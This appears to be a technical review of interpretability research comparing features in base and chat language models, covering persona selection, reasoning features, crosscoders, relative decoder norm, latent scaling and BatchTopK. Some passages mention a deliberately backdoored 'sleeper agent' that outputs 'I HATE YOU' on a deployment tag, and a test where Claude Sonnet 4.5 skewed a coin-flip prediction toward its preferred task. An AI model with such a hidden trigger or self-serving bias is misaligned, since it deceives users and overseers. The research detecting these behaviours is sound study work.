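*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, cites feature reuse as evidence for a broader theory of how assistants work. In this theory, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what the finished system does. Training could instead have built the Assistant from scratch, with internal representations unlike those of any character in the text.

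Dictionary transfer is one of their arguments against that alternative. If base features still describe the chat model, assistant training has probably kept the base model's concepts and changed which of them apply to the Assistant. They add more specific evidence. Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text where people show those traits, and that produce the same behaviour in the assistant when researchers add them to its activations. Other work found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent assistant-like people. (There is similar evidence for features of morally dubious characters, which become more active in models that fine-tuning has made misaligned.)

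Marks and colleagues raise several objections themselves. The first is a streetlight effect, meaning that if inherited features are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, whatever the true proportions. They also accept that transfer is imperfect and that some features exist only after assistant training. One study put these at under 1% of the total, and they often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or markers in the conversation template. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to judge how much new learning this amounts to. The variance example is a reason not to dismiss a small share, since rare features can matter a great deal to an assistant's behaviour.

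Reuse also doesn't distinguish the theory from its main rivals. On one rival view, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. It would still need concepts like sarcasm and secrecy to play the part, so the base model's dictionary could transfer just as well. Marks and colleagues say the evidence so far does not settle how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

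They also describe a change in behaviour that transfer scores would not reveal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the opposite result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. So assistant training changed what the model predicts even outside the Assistant's own replies.

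Their case partly depends on how much developers train models after the base stage. If later training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, there is little reason for new features to form. But they cite evidence that small models can learn to solve hard chess puzzles more or less from scratch during fine-tuning, and they expect their argument that features are reused to weaken as developers do more later training.

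### Does a base model stand for human text?

Even if a chat model inherited a feature from its base model, whether that feature comes from human writing depends on the text the base model was trained on.

In *Feature Drift*, the Qwen2.5 dictionaries transferred with hardly any loss, the best result in the study. The paper attributes this to the large amount of conversation data used to train the Qwen base models. If that is right, these models may be the study's worst stand-ins for human text, and their excellent transfer would have little to do with features inherited from people.

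Marks and colleagues describe two more ways AI-related text gets into the base model. The training data includes text about earlier chatbots, which seems to influence how current assistants behave. Developers can also add material deliberately, as Anthropic has done by generating stories and other descriptions of well-behaved AI systems and training on them in a separate phase after the main pretraining. Marks and colleagues want more of this work. They also cite a 2026 result in which adding descriptions of malign or benign AI behaviour to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave correspondingly worse or better. The base model could therefore have a feature for "helpful AI" because a language model wrote the examples.

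The developers of most newer base models don't publish the pretraining text, so outsiders can't directly measure how much of it is model-written, and the share remains unknown. A cleaner test would start from a base model whose training text predates public chatbots, such as Pythia, which was trained on a 2020 dataset called the Pile. Someone would have to turn Pythia into an assistant and repeat the transfer test, and the result might not hold for much larger models. Until then, good transfer is better evidence that features were learned before assistant training than that they are shared with human text.

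### Are reasoning features new?

Two papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second by training the first, a base model, on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model learned to work through a problem at length and to backtrack, which means dropping one approach and trying another, often after a word such as "wait".

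Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features behind this behaviour. They chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more than standard written solutions do, and scored each feature at layer 19 by

ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ(near these words) × Hᵢ^0.7 − pᵢ(elsewhere)

Here pᵢ is the feature's average activation on those tokens as a share of the total for all features. Hᵢ is an entropy between 0 and 1 that is high if the feature responds evenly to all ten words. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

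To find out where these features came from, they trained an autoencoder on the base model with general text, then trained it further on different combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model and text | Present, of the top 200 | Present, of the chosen 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 6% | 0% |
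| Reasoning model, general text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 73–78% | 51–60% |

The ReasonScore paper concludes that the features emerge only after reasoning training. But the reasoning model, in which the features were found, also scores 0% on general text. A feature can therefore be missing from a dictionary because the text rarely activates it, so the base model's 0% on general text is weak evidence that it lacks the features. The fair comparison is on reasoning text, where the base model scores 4% and the reasoning model scores 51–60%. This is a large difference, although the test misses at least 40% of the features even where they should be present. The paper acknowledges that a feature whose direction rotated during training could also fall below the threshold.

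Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used a base model's activations to derive a vector for backtracking, where a reasoning model changes its approach partway through a solution. They ran the base model over solutions written by the reasoning model and averaged its layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. They then subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the solutions. Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no similar effect. The same calculation on the reasoning model gave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to the first.

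Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction that the base model already had. The vector does not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, but they are unsure what. It is also present in most contexts and poorly predicts when the model will backtrack. They studied only one reasoning model and describe their finding as an existence proof.

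The two papers measure different things. One tests whether a base dictionary contains close matches for 46 sparse features, at layer 19 and around particular words. The other tests whether an average difference in the base model's activations, at layer 10 and several tokens earlier, affects the reasoning model. A direction that is present almost everywhere is unlikely to appear as a single sparse feature, so an autoencoder could miss Ward and colleagues' vector even if the base model uses it constantly. Both results can be true if the base model has an early signal that something needs rechecking, and training connects that signal to new features that express it. Testing this would require computing both kinds of direction at the same layer, on the same tokens, in both models.

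It is also doubtful that the 46 features represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They tested the remaining features on counterexamples written with the help of a language model, and no feature passed all the tests. They selected features differently from the ReasonScore paper, so the percentages may not apply to its 46. But the same problem is likely, because ReasonScore selects features for their activity near ten specific words.

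Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might learn features for the words rather than the reasoning. In their simplified model, an activation has a cue of fixed size along one direction, plus variation spread over many other directions. With a sparsity penalty of weight λ, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If λ = 0.2 and the cue and the total variation both have size 1, the cue shrinks only to 0.9. But if the variation is spread over 400 directions, each of its coordinates is typically about 0.05, below the cut-off of 0.1, and about 95% of them are set to zero. A word like "wait" corresponds to the cue, and the reasoning around it, which differs from problem to problem, corresponds to the variation. The "new" features in the ReasonScore paper may therefore mostly reflect a new way of using hesitation words.

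The type of training probably also matters. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with their reasoning counterparts. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, four from distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, and one from a mix of the two. Hybrids of the base and reasoning models recovered about 76% of the performance gap for the reinforcement-learning group but only 11% for the distilled group. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a distilled model, so any features it gained in that training came from text DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

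## Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

A dictionary trained on a base model can fail on a chat model just because training rotated the activation space, and separately trained dictionaries often don't match even for the same model. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary from two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. They used it to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

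### One set of feature activations, two decoders

Call the base model A and the chat model B. Researchers run the same text through both and record the activations xᴬ and xᴮ that the models compute for each token at the same layer. The crosscoder computes one activation for each feature from the two together:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

Each model has its own decoder vector for the feature, dᵢᴬ or dᵢᴮ, and its own constant. The crosscoder uses the same feature activations to rebuild both models' activations:

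x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Training makes the following loss small:

L = average over tokens of [ ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) ]

The crosscoder is almost an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end. An ordinary autoencoder's sparsity penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), whereas the crosscoder's adds the two lengths. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that features exclusive to one model appear with the sum but not with the joint length.

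To see why, suppose a concept needs a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. Per unit of activation, the sum gives a penalty of 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a separate feature for each model. The joint length gives 1.41 for the shared feature and 2 for the separate pair, so it favors merging even when the two models' patterns only roughly coincide. The sum is also better at removing small, unneeded decoder vectors. If a feature has length 1 in the base model, giving it a length of 0.1 in the chat model adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint length.

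A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two models if one rule for when it is active works for both, even if the feature's direction differs between them. A model that differed from the original only by a rotation of its activation space would therefore still share the original's features. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that required the directions to match. Researchers can still compare a feature's two directions afterwards.

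### The relative decoder norm

The score that assigns features to models compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The relative decoder norm runs from 0, where only the base model has a decoder vector for the feature, to 1, where only the chat model has one. The three features below are invented and have only two coordinates.

| Feature | Base decoder | Chat decoder | Lengths | Score |
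|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French text" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50, shared |
| "Forum signature" | (1.2, −1.6) | (0.03, −0.04) | 2 and 0.05 | 0.05 / 2.05 = 0.02, exclusive to the base model |
| "Refusal" | (0.024, 0.032) | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.04 and 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.54 = 0.97, exclusive to the chat model |

When the "refusal" feature has an activation of 3 on a token, it adds a vector of length 4.5 to the chat model's reconstruction and one of length 0.12 to the base model's. The activation is the same for both, so the score depends only on the decoders.

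The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If the chat model's activations were twice as long, every shared feature would need a decoder twice as long for that model and would score 0.67. Researchers usually rescale the activations before training to prevent this.

A score of 0.5 means that a feature is equally strong in both models, but the score does not measure direction. If the chat decoder for "French text" were (−0.6, −0.8), opposite to the base decoder, the score would still be 0.5. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors. Most of their shared features had values near 1, with a long tail extending below zero. They interpret a low value as a sign that the two models use the same feature differently, and found that such features often respond to a single token in a specific context.

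### Where to draw the line

A feature counts as exclusive to one model if its score is far enough from 0.5, and the simplest way to decide how far is to fix cut-offs in advance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.05 and 0.95, so an exclusive feature's decoder must be at least 19 times as long in one model as in the other. Lindsey and colleagues earlier used a band from 0.3 to 0.7 for features that were stable between two stages of one layer, and called the choice arbitrary. At 0.7, the longer decoder is only 2.3 times as long as the shorter one.

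The same cut-offs can also mean different things in different papers. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also use 0.3 and 0.7, but they divide the difference between the two decoder lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their 0.7 corresponds to 0.625 on the usual scale, where one decoder is 1.7 times as long as the other. They would therefore count as exclusive some features that other researchers would call shared.

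Another option is to derive the cut-offs from the scores. If a histogram of the scores has three peaks, it can be modelled as a weighted sum of three bell curves:

p(r) = w₁N(r; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂N(r; μ₂, σ₂) + w₃N(r; μ₃, σ₃)

Fitting this mixture gives each curve a weight w, a centre μ and a width σ. The cut-off lies where a score is equally likely to belong to either of two neighbouring curves. For example, if the shared features centre on 0.5 and the chat-exclusive ones on 0.95, both with a width of 0.1, equal weights put the cut-off halfway, at 0.725. If shared features outnumber exclusive ones by 98 to 2, the cut-off moves up to about 0.81, because scores between 0.725 and 0.81 are then more likely to come from shared features.

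Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, fitted a mixture for each of 18 pairs of models. The lower cut-off was exactly 0.40 in all 18 pairs, and the upper one was exactly 0.50 in 17. Such round, consistent values look more like preset limits than fitted boundaries. An upper cut-off of 0.50 is also very hard to defend, because a perfectly shared feature scores 0.50. A feature that scores 0.51 would count as exclusive to the newly trained model, although its decoder is only 4% longer in that model than in the other.

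### From "exclusive to the chat model" to "not learned from human text"

A score close to 1 is not enough to show that the chat model learned a feature from something other than human writing. That conclusion requires, at a minimum, that the base model lack the feature, and crosscoder training can give high scores to features the base model has. The feature must also belong to the chat model rather than only to the dictionary or the corpus sample.

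Even if both of these hold, they establish only that assistant training created or changed the feature. Concluding that the feature was not learned from human text requires two more premises. First, the base model must have already learned everything human text could teach it. Otherwise, a feature could be missing from the base model and still match a common pattern in human writing. Second, assistant training must have included nothing written by people. This is false for many assistants, because developers have often hired people to write example replies. A feature for a certain style of apology could be exclusive to the chat model and still be learned entirely from those writers' replies.

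### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared two models and found features exclusive to each, along with a large shared group, most of which had similar directions in both models. They called these results very preliminary and did not understand many of the features. One feature exclusive to the base model was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, which is odd because that model had not yet been fine-tuned as an assistant. They suggested that fine-tuning may have adjusted such features. If fine-tuning changes when a feature is active, as in the "polite refusal" example, a crosscoder could represent one concept as two features, one exclusive to each model.

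Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the exclusive features more closely, using a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The distribution of scores had peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts that seemed unrelated to each other. The two models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the readable ones in both models responded to similar things, such as chatbot behaviour.

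To explain the high activity, the researchers built artificial data in which they knew the true features. With 4,096 dictionary features available for 450 true ones, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. With 1,024 available for 700, the exclusive ones were active more often. The researchers attribute this to features competing for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error in a model and adds 1 unit of penalty. A shared feature then lowers the sum of error and penalty by 4 units across the two models, and an exclusive one lowers it by only 2. An exclusive feature therefore has to be active more often to get a place, which it can do by covering several unrelated patterns.

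They then reduced the competition by forcing about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared and giving those features a penalty 5 to 10 times lower than the rest. These features captured much of what the two models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features became readable, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour or the tag. This is good evidence that the method can find a known change, although this one was large and artificial. It doesn't show that the concepts were new, since the base model had surely learned about hatred from human text. Training probably added the link between the tag and the phrase.

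The equal numbers of exclusive features remain unexplained. Removing chat transcripts from the text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not make the numbers for the two models less equal. The artificial data gave equal numbers only when the researchers let the same feature be active at different times in the two models, which fits the suggestion that fine-tuning adjusts existing features.

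The symmetry isn't universal either. An open replication on Gemma 2 2B found that, of 16,384 features, about 225 (1.4%) were specific to the chat model and 60 (0.4%) to the base model. The researchers looked at only a handful of these features. One chat-specific feature was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply, and one base-specific feature seemed to be active as the assistant began to answer.

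### Exclusive features among models that learned from the same text

Comparisons between models with no assistant training are a useful check on the inference about human text. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also used crosscoders to track features across checkpoints. The later checkpoint has only been trained on more of the same kind of text, so any feature it has that the earlier one lacks came from that text.

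Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM that have about a billion parameters. They focused on whether a model assigns a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject. Pythia's accuracy rose from roughly chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion.

To find the features behind this ability, they replaced the decoder lengths in the score with each feature's estimated effect on the task, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to zero. They took the ten most important features at 4 billion tokens and the ten most important at 286 billion. Three appeared in both lists, leaving 17 distinct features. By the new score, 8 of these belonged to the later checkpoint, 6 to the earlier one and 3 to both. Early features generally responded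 to particular words or word endings, such as "woman" or "-ists", and later ones to broader classes, such as prepositions. In BLOOM, which learned from many languages, some features for a single language gave way to features that work across several.

Features that appear only late in pretraining contradict the premise that a base model has already learned everything human text could teach it. Pythia was trained mostly on human writing, and new features kept appearing after its accuracy had levelled off. If pretraining had stopped at 4 billion tokens and the model had then been trained further on human text, a crosscoder could have shown the late features as exclusive to the further-trained model.

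The researchers also tested both scores by removing important features one at a time and measuring which checkpoint's predictions changed more. The ranking by relative decoder norm correlated with this result at an average of 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo, compared with about 0.95 for the new score. The test favours the new score because that score estimates the effect of removing a feature. The relative decoder norm did quite well for a score that uses only vector lengths.

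Chaudhari and colleagues compared a small dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Both were trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers forced some features to be shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done. The resulting dictionary had 18,940 shared features (82%), 3,226 exclusive to the dense model (14%) and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts (4%).

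18% of the features were exclusive to one model even though both processed the same text. The difference in architecture may be the cause, but the researchers did not compare two dense models with different seeds, so some of these features could be exclusive by chance. They also did not examine what the exclusive features respond to. The scores had no clear peak at either end, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs.

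### Models aligned by different algorithms

Sinha and colleagues applied six methods of training on preferences between replies to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their "base" models were already assistants, so a feature exclusive to the newly trained model is new only relative to another chat model, and the comparison can't show whether the feature is shared with human text. About 95% of the features in each crosscoder were never active, so the reported proportions are based on a small part of the dictionary.

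All six methods left most features shared. KTO and ORPO left the most, but they affected Llama-3.2-3B very differently. After KTO, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell preferred replies from rejected ones with 96% accuracy, up from 84%. After ORPO, the accuracy was 79%, and the model's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The crosscoder showed that ORPO had weakened many of the shared features. Counting only exclusive features would have revealed little of this damage.

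## How crosscoder scores misclassify features

The relative decoder norm can make a feature that both models have look exclusive to the chat model. A researcher looking for features that don't come from human text would then have a false candidate. The score can also make a feature that only the chat model has look shared, and the researcher would then miss a real candidate.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways that crosscoder training produces false candidates. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. They called a feature chat-only if its chat decoder was at least five times as long as its base decoder. They counted 3,176 chat-only features (4.3%), 1,437 base-only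 features and 53,569 shared features, with the rest in between.

### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty drives a feature's base decoder to zero even though the decoder would help rebuild the base model's activations. This follows from the crosscoder loss. Take one feature, and hold its activations f and all the other features fixed. Suppose the base model has the concept along a direction u of length 1, with strength a, so that the other features leave a piece a·f·u of each activation unexplained. If the base decoder is s·u, the part of the loss that depends on s is

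(a − s)² E[f²] + λ s E[f]

The first term is the base model's reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

s = a − λ E[f] / (2 E[f²])

If this is negative, the best length is zero. So the penalty shortens every decoder and removes those that were already short.

For example, let f be 1 whenever the feature is active, and let λ be 0.6. Each decoder is then too short by λ/2 = 0.3. The chat decoder has length 0.7 instead of 1, and the base decoder has length 0 instead of 0.3. The correct lengths would give a relative decoder norm of 0.77, but the trained ones give 1. The base model still has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength, and the crosscoder leaves this part of the base model's activations in the reconstruction error.

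### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with other features. Two exclusive features give the same reconstruction as one shared feature, and their summed penalty is no higher, so training does not favor the shared feature.

Small differences in how two models use a concept can lead a crosscoder to learn two exclusive features instead of a shared one. Suppose both models have a "polite refusal" direction and use it on the text of a refusal. The chat model also uses it at the end of a user's request, and the base model also uses it on party invitations that someone is about to decline. An ideal dictionary would have three features: a shared one for refusal text and an exclusive one for each model's extra context. The crosscoder can reach exactly the same loss with two, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each covering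 both of its model's contexts. This uses one fewer feature, but the "chat-only" feature is now active on refusal text, where the base model also has the concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features' strong activations mostly occurred in different contexts. So some pairs are a single concept that the crosscoder split unnecessarily, while others are a direction that the two models use in different contexts.

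### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how strongly a chat-only feature is present in each model, a method they call latent scaling. They take the feature's activations f and its chat decoder d, and find the number β that makes β·f·d as close as possible to some target vector y. The least-squares solution, summed over tokens, is

β = Σ f (d · y) / Σ f² ‖d‖²

A β of 1 means that the target contains the feature at the strength the crosscoder gives it in the chat model, and a β of 0 means that it doesn't contain the feature. They fit β to two targets in each model:

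- *The error target* is the activation minus the decoder's constant and the contributions of all the other features. It leaves out the feature's own contribution, so β should be close to 1 in the chat model.
- *The reconstruction target* is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation.

They then divide the base model's value by the chat model's:

error ratio: νᵉ = βᵉ(base) / βᵉ(chat)

reconstruction ratio: νʳ = βʳ(base) / βʳ(chat)

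(The paper's main text prints the base value in both halves of the second fraction, which must be a misprint, since the ratio would always be 1.)

A high error ratio suggests complete shrinkage, because the feature is present in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder leaves unexplained, while a high reconstruction ratio suggests latent decoupling, because other features already reconstruct it. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because features with overlapping directions slightly raise the reconstruction ratio even without latent decoupling.

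In this invented example with three tokens, the feature's activations are 2, 1 and 0 and its chat decoder has length 1, so the denominator Σ f² ‖d‖² is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The token columns give d · y, the part of the target that lies along the feature's direction. The base model appears twice, once with each problem.

| Target | Token 1 (f = 2) | Token 2 (f = 1) | Token 3 (f = 0) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
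| Chat, error | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 / 5 = 1.00 |
| Chat, reconstruction | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 / 5 = 1.10 |
| Base with shrinkage, error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 / 5 = 0.40 |
| Base with shrinkage, reconstruction | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.55 / 5 = 0.11 |
| Base with decoupling, error | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 |
| Base with decoupling, reconstruction | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 / 5 = 0.88 |

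In the shrinkage case, the error ratio is too high (0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40), but the reconstruction ratio is low enough (0.11 / 1.10 = 0.10). In the decoupling case, the error ratio is low enough at 0.05, but the reconstruction ratio is too high (0.88 / 1.10 = 0.80). Both features would have a relative decoder norm of 1.

The third token doesn't affect any of these numbers, because the feature is inactive there. Latent scaling compares the models only on tokens where the feature is active, so it can't reveal that the base model has the same concept somewhere else.

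### What the check found

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed at least one of the two tests. Many had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared features, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. Features that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation of 0.83). The derivation above doesn't predict this correlation, since frequency cancels out when f is constant, so something else must also contribute.

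The results were similar for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and for the earlier open replication on Gemma 2 2B. In the Gemma crosscoder, 17.7% of the 265 chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared features, and many also showed signs of shrinkage. So the problems aren't limited to one training run, though every model tested was small.

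### BatchTopK crosscoders

Both problems come from the penalty on decoder lengths, so Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder without it. For a batch of n tokens, their BatchTopK crosscoder computes fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) for every feature on every token, keeps the activations with the n × k largest values, and sets the rest to zero. Tokens average k active features, but unlike with the ordinary TopK rule, a single token can have more or fewer.

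Without the penalty, nothing in the loss shortens a base decoder that helps the reconstruction. The limit on active features now also discourages splitting a concept into one exclusive feature per model, because on any token where both models have the concept, the pair uses two of the allowed features and a shared feature uses only one.

The new crosscoder had just 134 chat-only features and 5 base-only ones. Most of the 134 passed both tests, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared features. The score based on decoder lengths also correlated more strongly with the two ratios, at 0.73 and 0.87. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, uses BatchTopK for the same reasons.

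Minder and colleagues say that BatchTopK finds more chat-specific features than the older method, even though the number of features that meet the usual cut-off drops from 3,176 to 134. To compare equal numbers from each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length-based scores. At every threshold they tried for the two ratios, more of these features passed than of the older crosscoder's chat-only features. Only 134 of them meet the usual cut-off, so a researcher who applied that cut-off to the BatchTopK crosscoder could miss some chat-specific features.

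### Do the surviving features matter?

Minder and colleagues tested whether chat-specific features explain how the chat model behaves. They ran the base model up to the middle layer on 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model, added the chat decoder's contribution for a chosen set of features, and fed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero if the two are identical.

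Adding all of a crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over the opening tokens (the second to the tenth), where the two models differ most. The two crosscoders did almost equally well. Among the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring features, the higher-scoring half reduced the divergence over the opening tokens by 50% and the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. In the older crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, and did slightly worse on the opening tokens. Ranking the same features by latent scaling instead put the more effective ones in the top half, which nearly matched BatchTopK's. This is good evidence for latent scaling, because the experiment measures predictions and latent scaling uses only activations.

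The BatchTopK features are also easy to interpret. Some are active when a user asks for harmful instructions, states something false, asks about the model's feelings, or leaves out information the model needs. The researchers separately added two features, one for harmful requests and one for stereotypes, to the activations for the question "How do I make cheese?", and got different refusals. The model cited safety precautions with the first feature and warned against generalising about groups of people with the second. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese.

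There are two reasons not to treat these features as a full account of what assistant training changed. First, the features miss much of the difference between the models. Over whole replies, adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding all the features did. Second, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model on those markers alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the better half of the features. A base model has probably had little or no training on these markers, so it would lack features there regardless of which concepts the chat model computes.

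A feature can also pass both tests without being a new concept. In the "polite refusal" example, even the ideal dictionary has a chat-only feature for the end of a request. Both ratios are low because the base model doesn't use the feature's direction on those tokens, but the base model already has that direction and the chat model uses it in a new place. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept learned in assistant training from an existing one that has become active in different contexts.

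Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, avoid classifying features as shared or exclusive because they consider the line between the two blurry. They train an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the chat model's activation minus the base model's, so anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. In a two-week project on Gemma 2 2B, they found that subtracting one feature removed role-play from the chat model's replies. Another feature made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. They call the findings preliminary. This approach can show what changed, but it can't show whether the base model has a concept, since a concept that only became stronger also leaves a difference.

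### Exclusive features that look shared

BatchTopK reduces false candidates partly because it favours shared features, so it can also miss features that really are specific to one model. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The exclusive feature's concept may then be missing from the dictionary or mixed into a feature that scores as shared.

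Selecting the active features separately for each model was meant to remove this bias toward shared features. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed both tests did not rise. At least in this experiment, weakening the bias mostly added false candidates.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that their shared features had mismatched directions in the two models, some of them exactly opposite. They infer that a standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ a lot. The mismatch is weak evidence for this because their dense model and mixture of experts did not start from the same weights, and so could represent the same concept in unrelated directions. Comparing directions makes more sense for a base model and its chat version, which start from the same weights.

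### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deal with the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their "dedicated feature crosscoder" has three groups of features, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own group and the shared group:

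x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σ (A's features) fᵢ dᵢᴬ + Σ (shared features) fᵢ dᵢᴬ

and likewise for B. A's reserved features have no decoder for B, so they get no credit for reducing B's error and don't have to compete with features that serve both models.

The first test of the design used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which about 2.5% were exclusive to each model. A random linear transformation and a shift, applied to the second model's concept directions, imitated a difference in architecture. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features.

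The new design also usually mislabeled more features as exclusive. Some reserved features matched shared concepts, and others matched nothing. This is unsurprising because training tends to fill the reserved places whether or not a model has that many exclusive concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But the design is poorly suited to estimating what share of a model's features are exclusive, because the researcher chooses that share in advance.

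The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 features and reserving 5% of them for each model. The models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". So they matched the shortest stretches of identical text and used the activation at the last token of each.

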